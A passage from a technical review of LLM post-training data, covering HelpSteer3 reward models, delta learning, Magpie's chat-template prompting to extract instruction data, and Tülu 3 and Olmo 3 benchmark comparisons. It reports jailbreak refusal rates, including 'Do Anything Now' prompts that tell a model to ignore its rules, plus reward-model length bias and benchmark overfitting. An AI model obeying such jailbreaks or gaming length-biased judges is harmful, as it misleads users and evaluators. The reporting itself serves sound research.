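| Science only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |

The pair counts include ties, which NVIDIA left out of training. A reward model trained on all of HelpSteer3 did barely better than one trained on HelpSteer2, and no better than one trained only on HelpSteer3's science questions, which make up an eighth of the dataset. But the three English parts together beat each part separately on both tests, so adding data on new subjects helped. Adding the multilingual part then made the results worse, perhaps because comparisons that reward different things can partly cancel out when combined. A different vendor had labelled the multilingual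 part, and length affected its reward model much less. When the worse of two answers was also the longer one, accuracy fell by 25 points for the English reward model and by 6 for the multilingual one.

Larger preference datasets have helped elsewhere, though mostly on comparisons similar to the added data. Meta's reward models were still improving when the company stopped collecting data. Cui and colleagues raised their reward model's average accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0% by adding three public sets of human preferences to UltraFeedback. Three of the four tests in that average came from the same sources as the added data. On the fourth, which neither version of the model had trained on, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%.

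A reward model with higher accuracy on these tests doesn't always produce a better assistant. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct further with reinforcement learning. The English reward model raised its Arena-Hard score from 62.4% to 87.0%, above the 79.3% of GPT-4o's May 2024 version. The multilingual reward model had a higher RM-Bench score but raised the Arena-Hard score only to 69.8%. A model judge scored these answers too, so the English reward model's bias toward longer answers may explain part of its success.

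The result still shows how much a public dataset can add to a finished assistant. It doesn't show that public data can replace private data, because Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had already been through Meta's post-training.

### Learning from two weak models

Training a model to imitate answers worse than its own usually harms it. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training it to prefer the better of two such answers can still help. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model near or above the level of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. Supervised training on the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

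In a simpler experiment, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer before training. After supervised training on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO with three headings preferred to two, it used 81, turning almost every word into a heading. The model had learned to use more headings and went far beyond the number in either example. The same mechanism can let a pair of weak answers improve a strong model, but it can also turn a small bias in the labels into a large one.

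Geng and colleagues' main experiment used the 271,000 prompts behind Tülu 3's preference data. Tülu 3's developers had large models answer the prompts and GPT-4o choose between the answers. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from a small model and an even smaller one in the same family, and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred, without checking which was better. Both datasets were used to train the same starting model with DPO.

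| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks | Average of the model that wrote the preferred answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) | 57.2 | |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3's own | 63.0 | Several larger models |

The best weak pairs matched Tülu 3's data. Some of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a better teacher, because Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on a competition maths test and the starting model scored 31.2. That explanation fits the Llama result on GSM8K less well, because the model improved from 76.0% to 81.5% by learning from the preferred answers of a model that scored 75.7%.

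A small proof supports the idea. Geng and colleagues consider a classifier whose accuracy depends on how closely its weights point in the true direction $\theta^*$. Two teachers with unit-length weights $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ have alignments $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$ with that direction, and preference training pushes the student along the difference between them:

$$(\theta_c - \theta_r) \cdot \theta^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0$$

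If the teachers have alignments of 0.5 and 0.3, for instance, they are right 67% and 60% of the time. The difference between them still has a component of 0.2 in the true direction, which can improve a student that has an alignment of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. The rest of the difference is noise that could push the student the wrong way. In a space with many dimensions, that noise rarely lines up with the student's mistakes, so most pairs of teachers help if training stops early enough. Language models are far more complicated, but the argument shows why neither teacher has to be better than the student.

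Absolute quality still matters up to a point. The researchers made 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of seven sizes. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired answers grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Gains were smaller when the preferred answers were much worse than the student's own, but once they were about as good, further improvement in the preferred answers added little. Two datasets made the student worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and the rejected ones from a model nearly as good. DPO had lowered the probability of both responses, as in case B above, and both were better than what the student could write.

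These results suggest that the expensive part of preference data is less necessary, but the training still depends on company models. Alibaba had already post-trained the small Qwen assistants, and Tülu 3's SFT stage had used GPT-4o's answers. The experiment shows that the preference stage doesn't need a strong teacher when an earlier stage has had one.

### Do borrowed comparisons go out of date?

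As a model improves, its answers differ in ways that older comparisons don't cover. In NVIDIA's ratings, the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in the first HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2, because nearly all the newer answers were coherent. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. A reward model trained on the older answers learns partly to spot incoherence, which helps little in choosing between two fluent answers when one has a factual mistake. This probably contributed to the poor RewardBench scores of models trained on the older datasets.

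For DPO, a fixed dataset seems to lose value gradually as models outgrow it. UltraFeedback's weaker answers still helped the newer Llama models, but only by 0.6 points for the 8B model and 1.2 for the 3B. Tülu 3 8B gained 2.1 points from preferred answers well below its own level and 6.2 from answers at about its level.

Training a model on its own new answers doesn't always add much. After DPO on HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had the model write 10 new answers to each of 20,000 prompts, scored them with their reward model and trained on the best and worst. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 8.04 to 8.09 and its Arena-Hard score from 41.8% to 42.5%, but both gains were within the noise, and its AlpacaEval score fell by 1.5 points. Because the model had already been trained on the borrowed pairs, these results don't show how a model trained only on fresh comparisons would have done.

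## Magpie against Llama 3 8B Instruct

In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 as both base models and finished assistants, but kept its post-training data private. Meta's model card describes that data as public instruction datasets plus "over 10M human-annotated examples". Two months later, *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the released assistants could generate substitute data. The researchers tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on 300,000 of the generated examples and compared it with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had made from the same base. The two were about equal on chat benchmarks, but Meta's model was far better at maths.

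Meta didn't say how many of the 10 million examples were demonstrations and how many were comparisons, and the European Open Source AI Index criticizes the model card for lacking detail on training data. In its announcement of Llama 3, Meta (2024) said it had used SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. It credited some of its biggest improvements to careful curation and several rounds of checks on the annotations.

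### How Magpie gets a model to write questions

Post-training puts every conversation into a fixed layout called a *chat template*, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Normally the user supplies a question and the model continues with an answer. Magpie gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues with a user's question, because that is what followed the marker in its post-training data.

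| Part of the template | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | Supplied | Supplied |
| "What material should I use to build a nest?" | Model writes it | Supplied |
| Markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's | | Supplied |
| The answer | | Model writes it |

In step 1 the model samples with some randomness, so each run can give a different question. In step 2 it always picks the most probable token.

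It's a little surprising that this works, since instruction tuning usually trains a model only on the answers. Xu and colleagues report that Magpie works even on models trained that way, and suspect that these models keep an implicit memory of the questions they saw.

Self-Instruct, the method behind Alpaca, tends to produce questions close to its human-written examples. The Magpie paper compared the two methods by having Llama 3 8B Instruct generate 100,000 examples with each, then tuning the base model separately on each set. The Magpie examples gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 20.2%, against 7.2% for Self-Instruct. On Arena-Hard the figures were 15.7% and 4.0%.

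### Four million examples for about $1,500

Llama 3 8B Instruct generated 3 million examples, called Magpie-Air, in 206 GPU-hours, which cost about $360 at the cloud prices Xu and colleagues used. The 70-billion-parameter version generated 1 million examples, called Magpie-Pro, in 614 GPU-hours, which cost about $1,100. Nearly all of the time was spent generating answers, with questions taking about 3% or less.

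The researchers then filtered the data. Llama 3 8B Instruct rated the quality and difficulty of each question, a reward model scored the answers, and an embedding model found repeated questions. For the main Magpie-Pro set, the researchers removed repeats, questions rated below average and answers with very low scores, then kept the 300,000 examples with the longest answers. Choosing long answers made little difference to the win rate, although it looks like a way to please a model judge. Between two other filters that differed only in this step, the length-corrected win rate was 25.2% with it and 24.9% without it.

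Filtering as a whole raised Magpie-Pro's win rate from 21.7% to 25.1%. Increasing the unfiltered Magpie-Air data from 300,000 to 3 million examples helped less, raising the win rate by 1 point and the Arena-Hard score by 0.3. Gains this small could be noise, although Xu and colleagues say that quantity "plays a critical role".

### Results on the same base model

Every row below starts from Llama 3 8B. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

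| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.7% | 6.5% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| UltraChat | 208,000 | 8.3% | 3.6% | 65.2% | 50.6% |
| UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 272,000 | 18.4% | 14.8% | | |
| Tülu 2 mixture | 326,000 | 9.9% | 5.4% | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6% | 8.7% | 66.0% | 48.8% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.9% | 8.2% | 65.7% | 67.0% |
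| GenQA | 6.47 million | 9.1% | 3.0% | 63.5% | 43.1% |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1% | 18.9% | 64.3% | 47.9% |
| Magpie-Pro with extra reasoning | 450,000 | | | 65.7% | 63.1% |
| Meta's private data (Llama 3 8B Instruct) | Over 10 million | 22.9% | 20.6% | 67.8% | 71.7% |

On AlpacaEval 2, the Magpie model was 2 points ahead of Meta's. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the two directly, the Magpie model won 52.1% of comparisons after correction for response length. Both leads are within two standard errors, so the safest reading is a tie. On Arena-Hard, Meta's model was 1.7 points ahead. On WildBench, which has 1,024 tasks from logs of real chatbot conversations, the Magpie model beat models trained on other public datasets across the categories. Xu and colleagues describe its results on the three benchmarks as comparable to those of Meta's model.

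On tests with right answers, Meta's model led by 3.6 points on MMLU and 24 points on GSM8K. Magpie-Pro contains few reasoning problems, so the researchers generated 150,000 more examples of maths, code and reasoning, using a system prompt to tell the model what kind of user to expect. Adding these closed about two thirds of the GSM8K gap.

OpenHermes 2.5 averaged 66.2% on seven knowledge and reasoning tests, the same as Meta's model within rounding error, but its chat scores were about half as high as that model's. So one public dataset matched Meta's model on chat and another matched it on knowledge and reasoning, but neither matched it on both. Among the public datasets, size was a poor guide to quality. GenQA, the largest, had the worst Arena-Hard score.

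The Magpie model was also less safe. It refused 80% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, while Meta's refused 93%. Fewer than 1% of Magpie's examples contain potentially harmful questions or answers, so the dataset has few examples of refusals to learn from.

### Copying a model onto its own base

A 70-billion-parameter assistant generated Magpie-Pro's answers, so the 8-billion-parameter student learned from a stronger model than the one it was compared with. Magpie-Air removes that advantage by using answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. That experiment therefore measures how much of the effect of Meta's post-training can be transferred to the base model by training it on 300,000 of the Instruct model's answers.

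The model trained on filtered Magpie data nearly matched its teacher, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval 2, scoring 22.7% against 22.9%. It fell much further behind on the hard technical requests in Arena-Hard, scoring 14.9% against 20.6%, and on the maths problems in GSM8K, scoring 52.2% against 71.7%.

Part of that loss may come from leaving out preference training. Meta said that PPO and DPO greatly improved Llama 3's reasoning and coding. According to Meta, a model sometimes produces the right reasoning for a hard question but fails to select it, and preference training teaches it to do so. Training on a single answer per question can't teach this as directly. A simpler explanation is that Magpie-Air contained too little maths.

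Xu and colleagues also used a different teacher, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, to answer the same Magpie-Air questions. The student's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 22.7% to 15.0%, and its Arena-Hard score from 14.9% to 13.7%. The loss of a third on AlpacaEval 2 isn't slight, although they describe the results as a slight degradation and conclude that Magpie depends little on which model writes the answers. The weaker version still beat every other public SFT dataset they tried, including WildChat, which has answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the questions themselves evidently helped.

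A follow-up, *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), varied the model that answered a set of 100,000 Magpie questions and concluded that a stronger model doesn't necessarily write better training answers.

### Preference training and later versions

The researchers next added a DPO stage. For each of 100,000 questions, the Llama assistant wrote five answers, and a public reward model picked the best and worst. The model trained on Magpie-Pro then scored 35.7% on Arena-Hard, compared with 20.6% for Meta's model, and 50.1% on AlpacaEval 2, nominally a tie with GPT-4 Turbo. The second score is better read as a sign of how far preference training can move a judged chat score than as evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model matches GPT-4 Turbo.

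Later releases from the same team, published as Magpie-Align, show chat and maths scores moving separately. *Llama 3 8B Magpie Align SFT v0.3*, trained without preference data on a mixture that included the extra reasoning examples and 200,000 Chinese ones, scored 20.6% on Arena-Hard, the same as Meta's model. Three other versions combined SFT with DPO:

| Version | Arena-Hard | WildBench | GSM8K without worked examples |
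|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 3 8B Magpie Align v0.1* | 32.4% | 39.3 | 54.6% |
| *Llama 3 8B Magpie Align v0.2* | 37.5% | 42.7 | 46.7% |
| *Llama 3 8B Magpie Align v0.3* | 42.2% | 41.1 | 50.0% |

The second version added the 150,000 reasoning examples, but its maths score fell by 8 points. It also used different preference labels, so the examples may not have caused the drop. Arena-Hard scores improved steadily and did not show the decline in maths.

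The team's newer *MagpieLM 8B Chat v0.1*, built on Llama 3.1, scored 48.4% on Arena-Hard, and Magpie-Align claims that it outperforms Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Google's Gemma-2-9b-it generated MagpieLM's training answers, so this version also drew on another company's post-training.

### How Arena conversations raise chat scores

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured how much a chat score can rise when the training data resembles the test. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere three times, on about 166,000 examples each time, changing only the share that came from Chatbot Arena, the source of Arena-Hard's prompts. The other examples came from Cohere's private mixture of instruction, multilingual, maths and coding data. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

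| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Changing the mixture was enough to match Meta's assistant on this test, without preference training or tuning the settings. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena-style prompts. MMLU is weak evidence for that, because scores barely change with any fine-tuning data, as the Llama 3 results above show. Maths or coding scores would have been a better check. The gain could come from the Arena questions, the answers paired with them, or both.

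Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that Arena-Hard has fixed prompts and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that the same gain is possible on the live leaderboard. That's right, though Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the live prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. The objection matters less for Magpie, since its claim to match Meta is based partly on Arena-Hard.

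Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of this data, while 41 fully open models together received 8.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Magpie models weren't trained on Arena conversations, but they may have benefited in a similar way because Magpie-Pro's questions are close to what people ask chatbots. More than half are requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and maths. Among the other SFT datasets, WildChat, which consists of real conversations, gave the best chat scores.

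### Recovering private data from released weights

Magpie's 300,000 examples are about 3% of the number Meta reported, but Magpie generated them with a model that Meta had already trained on its own examples. The experiment shows that outsiders can cheaply recover much of the effect of a company's private data once the company releases the assistant's weights. It does not show that the company could have done without that data.

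Xu and colleagues left open whether the generated questions were copies of training data. Nobody outside Meta can check this for Llama 3, but Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked it for OLMo 2, a model whose post-training data is public, in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter version with the opening of its chat template, generated a million samples, and searched the 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for each sample's closest match.

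Comparing the text character by character found almost no copies. But in one case the model had reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same sum, correct answer and working, changing only the wrong options and some wording. Character matching gave this pair a similarity of 0.70, below the usual cutoff of 0.9, while an embedding model, which compares meaning, gave it 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching misses at least 90% of the data that can be extracted. They set their own cutoff for embeddings by judgement, after reading examples. Coverage was uneven, with the model more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones had also appeared earlier in its training.

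They then trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with the same base model trained on the original data.

| SFT data | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.2% | 73.8% | 20.8% | 66.2% |
| Extracted | 60.5% | 78.5% | 17.1% | 50.3% |

The extracted set did better on grade-school maths, somewhat worse on the harder MATH problems, and much worse on IFEval, probably because it had too few examples with precise constraints. Google's Gemini 2.5 filtered and processed the data, which may have helped. Still, the results are direct evidence that a released assistant can generate most of a usable replacement for its own training set.

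Models can also leak their reinforcement learning data. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained from Qwen 2.5 on public maths problems, reproduced some of those problems word for word, although its training rewarded it for answering problems, not for writing them. In a separate run, Barbero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 57,000 problems, extracted 57,000 problems from the trained model, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 7B on the extracted set. The two trained models did about equally well on four maths benchmarks.

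The technique needs control of the chat template, which companies don't normally give users of closed models. Llama 3's weights are public, but its licence forbids using the model's outputs to improve any large language model outside the Llama 3 family. This limits which models can be trained on Magpie's original datasets, even though anyone can download them.

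## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: fully public recipes against company models

On Llama 3 8B, one public dataset matched Meta's assistant on chat and another matched it on knowledge and reasoning, but none matched it on both. In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, tried to match Meta on every skill at once. For *Tülu 3*, they post-trained the Llama 3.1 base models and published their data, code and intermediate models. At the time, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data.

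Across 12 tests, the Tülu 3 models averaged about 2 points more than Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta made from the same base models. Nearly all of that lead came from the judged chat tests and the safety tests. Meta's models did better on a second group of tests, which the Tülu 3 researchers had set aside during development.

### Collecting prompts and removing test questions

The researchers reviewed public datasets by hand and collected 23 million candidate prompts, 22 million of them from one maths collection. They used 939,344 prompts for supervised training. Public datasets supplied 57% of these and Ai2 generated the other 43%, according to Ai2's blog post *Tülu 3*, published with the paper.

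Models asked to write thousands of problems tend to repeat themselves. To avoid this, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write each problem for a different persona, drawn from about 250,000 short descriptions such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks". The problems covered maths, Python and following precise instructions. The instruction-following problems used the same 25 types of constraint as IFEval, so Tülu 3's IFEval score partly reflects practice on that test's format.

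For licensing reasons, the researchers excluded the well-known datasets ShareGPT, whose users had never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations, and HelpSteer2, whose prompts came from ShareGPT.

They then looked for test questions in the training prompts. For each test question, they marked every token that fell within an eight-token run also found in a training prompt. If a single training prompt matched more than half of the question's tokens, they counted the question as leaked. They dropped any dataset that leaked more than 2% of a test's questions, unless it was too useful to lose, in which case they removed only the matching examples. NuminaMath-TIR, a set of maths problems with solutions, lost 11.3% of its examples this way.

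This method catches a maths problem with only the numbers changed, but it can miss one that has been thoroughly reworded. The researchers also tried comparing meanings with an embedding model, but found it hard to tell a reworded test question from a different question on the same topic.

### What each stage added

The averages below cover all 12 tests.

| Stage | Training data | 8B average | 70B average |
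|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 examples | 60.6 | 72.6 |
| DPO | 271,409 pairs (8B) or 334,302 pairs (70B) | 64.7 | 76.2 |
| RLVR | 29,946 tasks with checkable answers | 65.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Meta's private data | 62.9 | 74.1 |

In supervised training, the new mixture raised the 8B model's average score about 12 points above the older Tülu 2 mixture's. Individual parts mostly improved the skills they covered. Without the maths data, the 8B model's GSM8K score fell from 76.2% to 64.1%, and without the persona data, its IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 53.6%. Removing WildChat, the set of real chatbot conversations, lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.4% to 7.5%. The average was still rising at the full mixture size, whereas LIMA's scores stayed flat as more of the same kind of data was added.

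Much of this data came from closed models. The researchers kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it, and otherwise usually had GPT-4o write a new one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers to the new Python problems. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude wrote at least 46% of the answers, and probably more, since this figure counts only sources whose writer the paper identifies. OpenAssistant and No Robots, the two general chat sets written by people, supplied less than 2% of the examples.

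For most of its preference-training pairs, Tülu 3 followed UltraFeedback's method with newer models, using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 as the grader. Like Zephyr, it paired the best answer with a random lower-graded one. In 19,444 pairs, one answer came from Tülu 3's own SFT model. Including these pairs gave better results than using only other models' answers, which supports Meta's reasons for collecting comparisons on its latest model.

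Adding new prompts helped more than adding pairs for existing prompts. When the researchers expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by using more of the answers to the same prompts, the average score barely changed. The choice of judge also made little difference, as a test model averaged 57.3 with GPT-4o's labels and 57.2 with labels from the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B.

They also changed the DPO loss to divide each answer's change in log probability, $\Delta(y)$, by the answer's length in tokens:

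$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \left[ \frac{\Delta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta(y_l)}{|y_l|} \right] \right)$$

Ordinary DPO adds up the change over every token, so a long answer can reach a large total through tiny changes. The new version divides that total by the number of tokens, so a gain of 20 counts as 0.2 per token for a 100-token answer and 0.05 for a 400-token one. In an early trial, the SFT model averaged 55.7, ordinary DPO 55.2 and the new version 57.3. The researchers tried six settings for the new version and one for ordinary DPO, so some of that difference may come from tuning.

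DPO brought the 8B model's largest gains in chat and maths. Its score rose from 12.4% to 33.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 31.5% to 42.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. But the model's safety score fell from 93.1% to 87.2%.

**Checkable tasks.** The last stage used the training questions from GSM8K and MATH, plus instructions with IFEval-style constraints. Training kept RLHF's penalty for drift but replaced the reward model's score with a program's verdict on the model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

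$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if a program judges } y \text{ correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 8B model gained 3.3 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval, the three tests that supplied the tasks or their format. Its average over all 12 tests rose by only 0.4 points, and the 70B model's average didn't change. For the 405B model, the researchers used only the 7,500 MATH questions and stopped after 75 training steps for lack of computing power. DPO had lowered that model's MATH score from 63.4% to 59.9%, and this training raised it to 67.3%.

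### Tülu 3 against Llama 3.1 Instruct, skill by skill

| Test | Llama 8B | Tülu 8B | Llama 70B | Tülu 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.2 | 68.2 | 85.3 | 83.1 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 20.2 | 29.1 | 46.4 | 46.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55.1 | 55.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 71.9 | 69.0 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 61.5 | 62.6 | 77.0 | 74.3 |
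| MATH | 42.5 | 43.7 | 56.4 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 83.4 | 87.6 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
| HumanEval (coding, 10 tries) | 86.3 | 83.9 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter checks) | 82.9 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 24.2 | 34.5 | 33.4 | 49.8 |
| Safety | 75.2 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 88.3 |

Meta's models were better at coding and MMLU at both sizes, and Tülu 3 was much better on AlpacaEval 2 and safety. Without those last two scores, the models are practically tied, with recalculated averages of 66.1 for Tülu 3 and 65.6 for Llama at 8B, and 77.7 and 78.0 at 70B. Tülu 3's overall lead of 2 points at 70B is also uncertain, because three SFT runs that differed only in random seed averaged between 70.0 and 72.6, and the researchers kept the best one. The 8B result on BigBench-Hard is unclear too, since another table in the paper has Tülu 3 ahead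 by 66.0 to 62.8.

A tie across ten tests is still much better than earlier public datasets had done. In the same evaluation, a Magpie model scored 49.0% on AlpacaEval 2, well above both 8B models here, but only 5.1% on MATH and 38.8% on IFEval. Lambert and colleagues note that many of the lowest scores result from failures to follow the tests' answer format.

The safety score averages six tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, two of which also check that it answers harmless ones. At 8B, Tülu 3 beat Llama on all six. At 70B, it clearly lost one, a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which tell the model to ignore its rules. Tülu 3 refused 67.7% of them and Llama refused 80.0%. Tülu 3's SFT version had refused 93.7%, so later training made it more vulnerable to these jailbreaks. Two of the six tests come from the same projects as 100,000 of Tülu 3's training examples, which probably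 helped it. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that look alarming, the 70B model scored 92.4% to Llama's 87.1%, so it wasn't just refusing more often.

### Tests set aside during development

Choosing data by its effect on 12 tests can produce a model that is good mainly at those tests. To check for this, the researchers prepared seven other tests and didn't look at Tülu 3's scores on them while building it.

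| Test | Llama 8B | Tülu 8B | Llama 70B | Tülu 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 28.8 | 35.7 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU) | 49.1 | 44.3 | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 64.2 | 59.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 39.3 | 35.4 | 62.4 | 49.8 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 15.5 | 7.4 | 26.4 | 21.6 |
| IFEval-OOD (new constraints) | 26.1 | 24.3 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
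| HREF (varied instructions) | 38.5 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 42.3 |
| Average | 36.4 | 34.2 | 51.3 | 47.2 |

Llama scored higher on every test except GPQA. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Tülu 3, because Meta may have used some of these tests during development. Formatting also accounts for part of the maths result. Tülu 3 had learned from MATH to write in the LaTeX typesetting language, and it kept doing so on DeepMind Mathematics, where this caused errors both in its working and in the program that read its answers.

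But a model that can't drop a habit from its training data is less useful, and a 7-point lead on MATH that becomes a 13-point deficit elsewhere is a reason to be cautious about the first table. Both companies' models have the same problem on IFEval. IFEval-OOD has the same structure as IFEval but uses 52 new constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The 8B Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD. Lambert and colleagues conclude that models generally overfit to IFEval.

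The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's statement that Tülu 3 surpasses Llama 3.1 Instruct. Starting from the same base model as Meta, Ai2 came close to Meta's result with a public dataset and a far smaller estimated budget. On tests that neither side is known to have targeted, it was 2 to 4 points behind. It needed about a million examples rather than a thousand, and it relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's post-training throughout. Later researchers have selected smaller subsets of Tülu 3's data, but these draw on the same answers.

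### Olmo 3: public from the first token

Ai2 next applied the recipe to its own base models, whose pretraining data is also public. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the resulting assistants were competitive with open-weight models of similar size and with GPT-4o mini. In the successor, *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) added step-by-step reasoning and released models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the data and checkpoints from every stage.

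Each size comes in two main versions: Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Instruct's training adds preference pairs that favour concise replies and examples of calling software tools. Both versions go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and a public collection called Dolci contains a separate dataset for each stage. For Think, the researchers gathered prompts from other public projects, filtered them heavily, and had models write long reasoning traces as answers. The preference pairs use delta learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's.

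In the Interconnects conversation with Finbarr Timbers, who also worked on the model, Lambert says Olmo 3's SFT data came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Olmo 3 therefore relied less on closed models than Tülu 3 did, but it still depended on models that companies post-trained with data they keep private.

The table shows the 32B Think model's scores at successive stages of training. The last row is an average recalculated from all 17 tests in the paper's comparison.

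| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR (Olmo 3) | Longer RLVR (Olmo 3.1) | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
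| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 69.0 |
| Average of 17 tests | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 | 74.8 |

Olmo 3.1 has a higher average than Qwen 3 only because of two tests, IFBench and safety. On the other 15, Qwen 3 averages 77.6 and Olmo 3.1 averages 76.4. A later Qwen model of the same size, Qwen 3 VL 32B Think, averages 78.1 on all 17 tests.

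Ettinger and colleagues produced Olmo 3.1 without new data. After the first release, they trained on the same reinforcement learning tasks for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, going from 750 steps to 2,300. This added about 3 points to the average, more than either DPO or the original RLVR stage had. Performance was still improving when they ran out of computing power and stopped. At this stage, the amount of training limited the model at least as much as its public data did.

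Ettinger and colleagues also report that the Instruct models beat Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 assistants of comparable size but remain behind Qwen 3. Among other fully open models, the closest competitor to Think is K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. K2-V2 scored 70.3% on AIME 2025 under the limit of about 32,000 tokens that Ettinger and colleagues set for every model, whereas its own developers allow 128,000. Those developers uploaded a newer pretraining checkpoint in January 2026, after Olmo 3's release.

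### How much of the gap comes from the base model

Nobody outside Alibaba can train Qwen 3 32B's base model on Dolci, because the company hasn't released the model. The base model of the smaller Qwen 3 8B is available, so we can compare Qwen 3 8B with Olmo 3 7B before and after post-training.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B, base | Qwen 3 8B, base | Olmo 3 7B Think | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 40.0 | 51.6 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
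| BigBench-Hard | 63.5 | 76.5 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| HumanEval (HumanEval+ for the assistants) | 49.1 | 71.7 | 89.9 | 80.2 |
| MMLU (average of four subject groups for the base models) | 67.6 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 85.4 |

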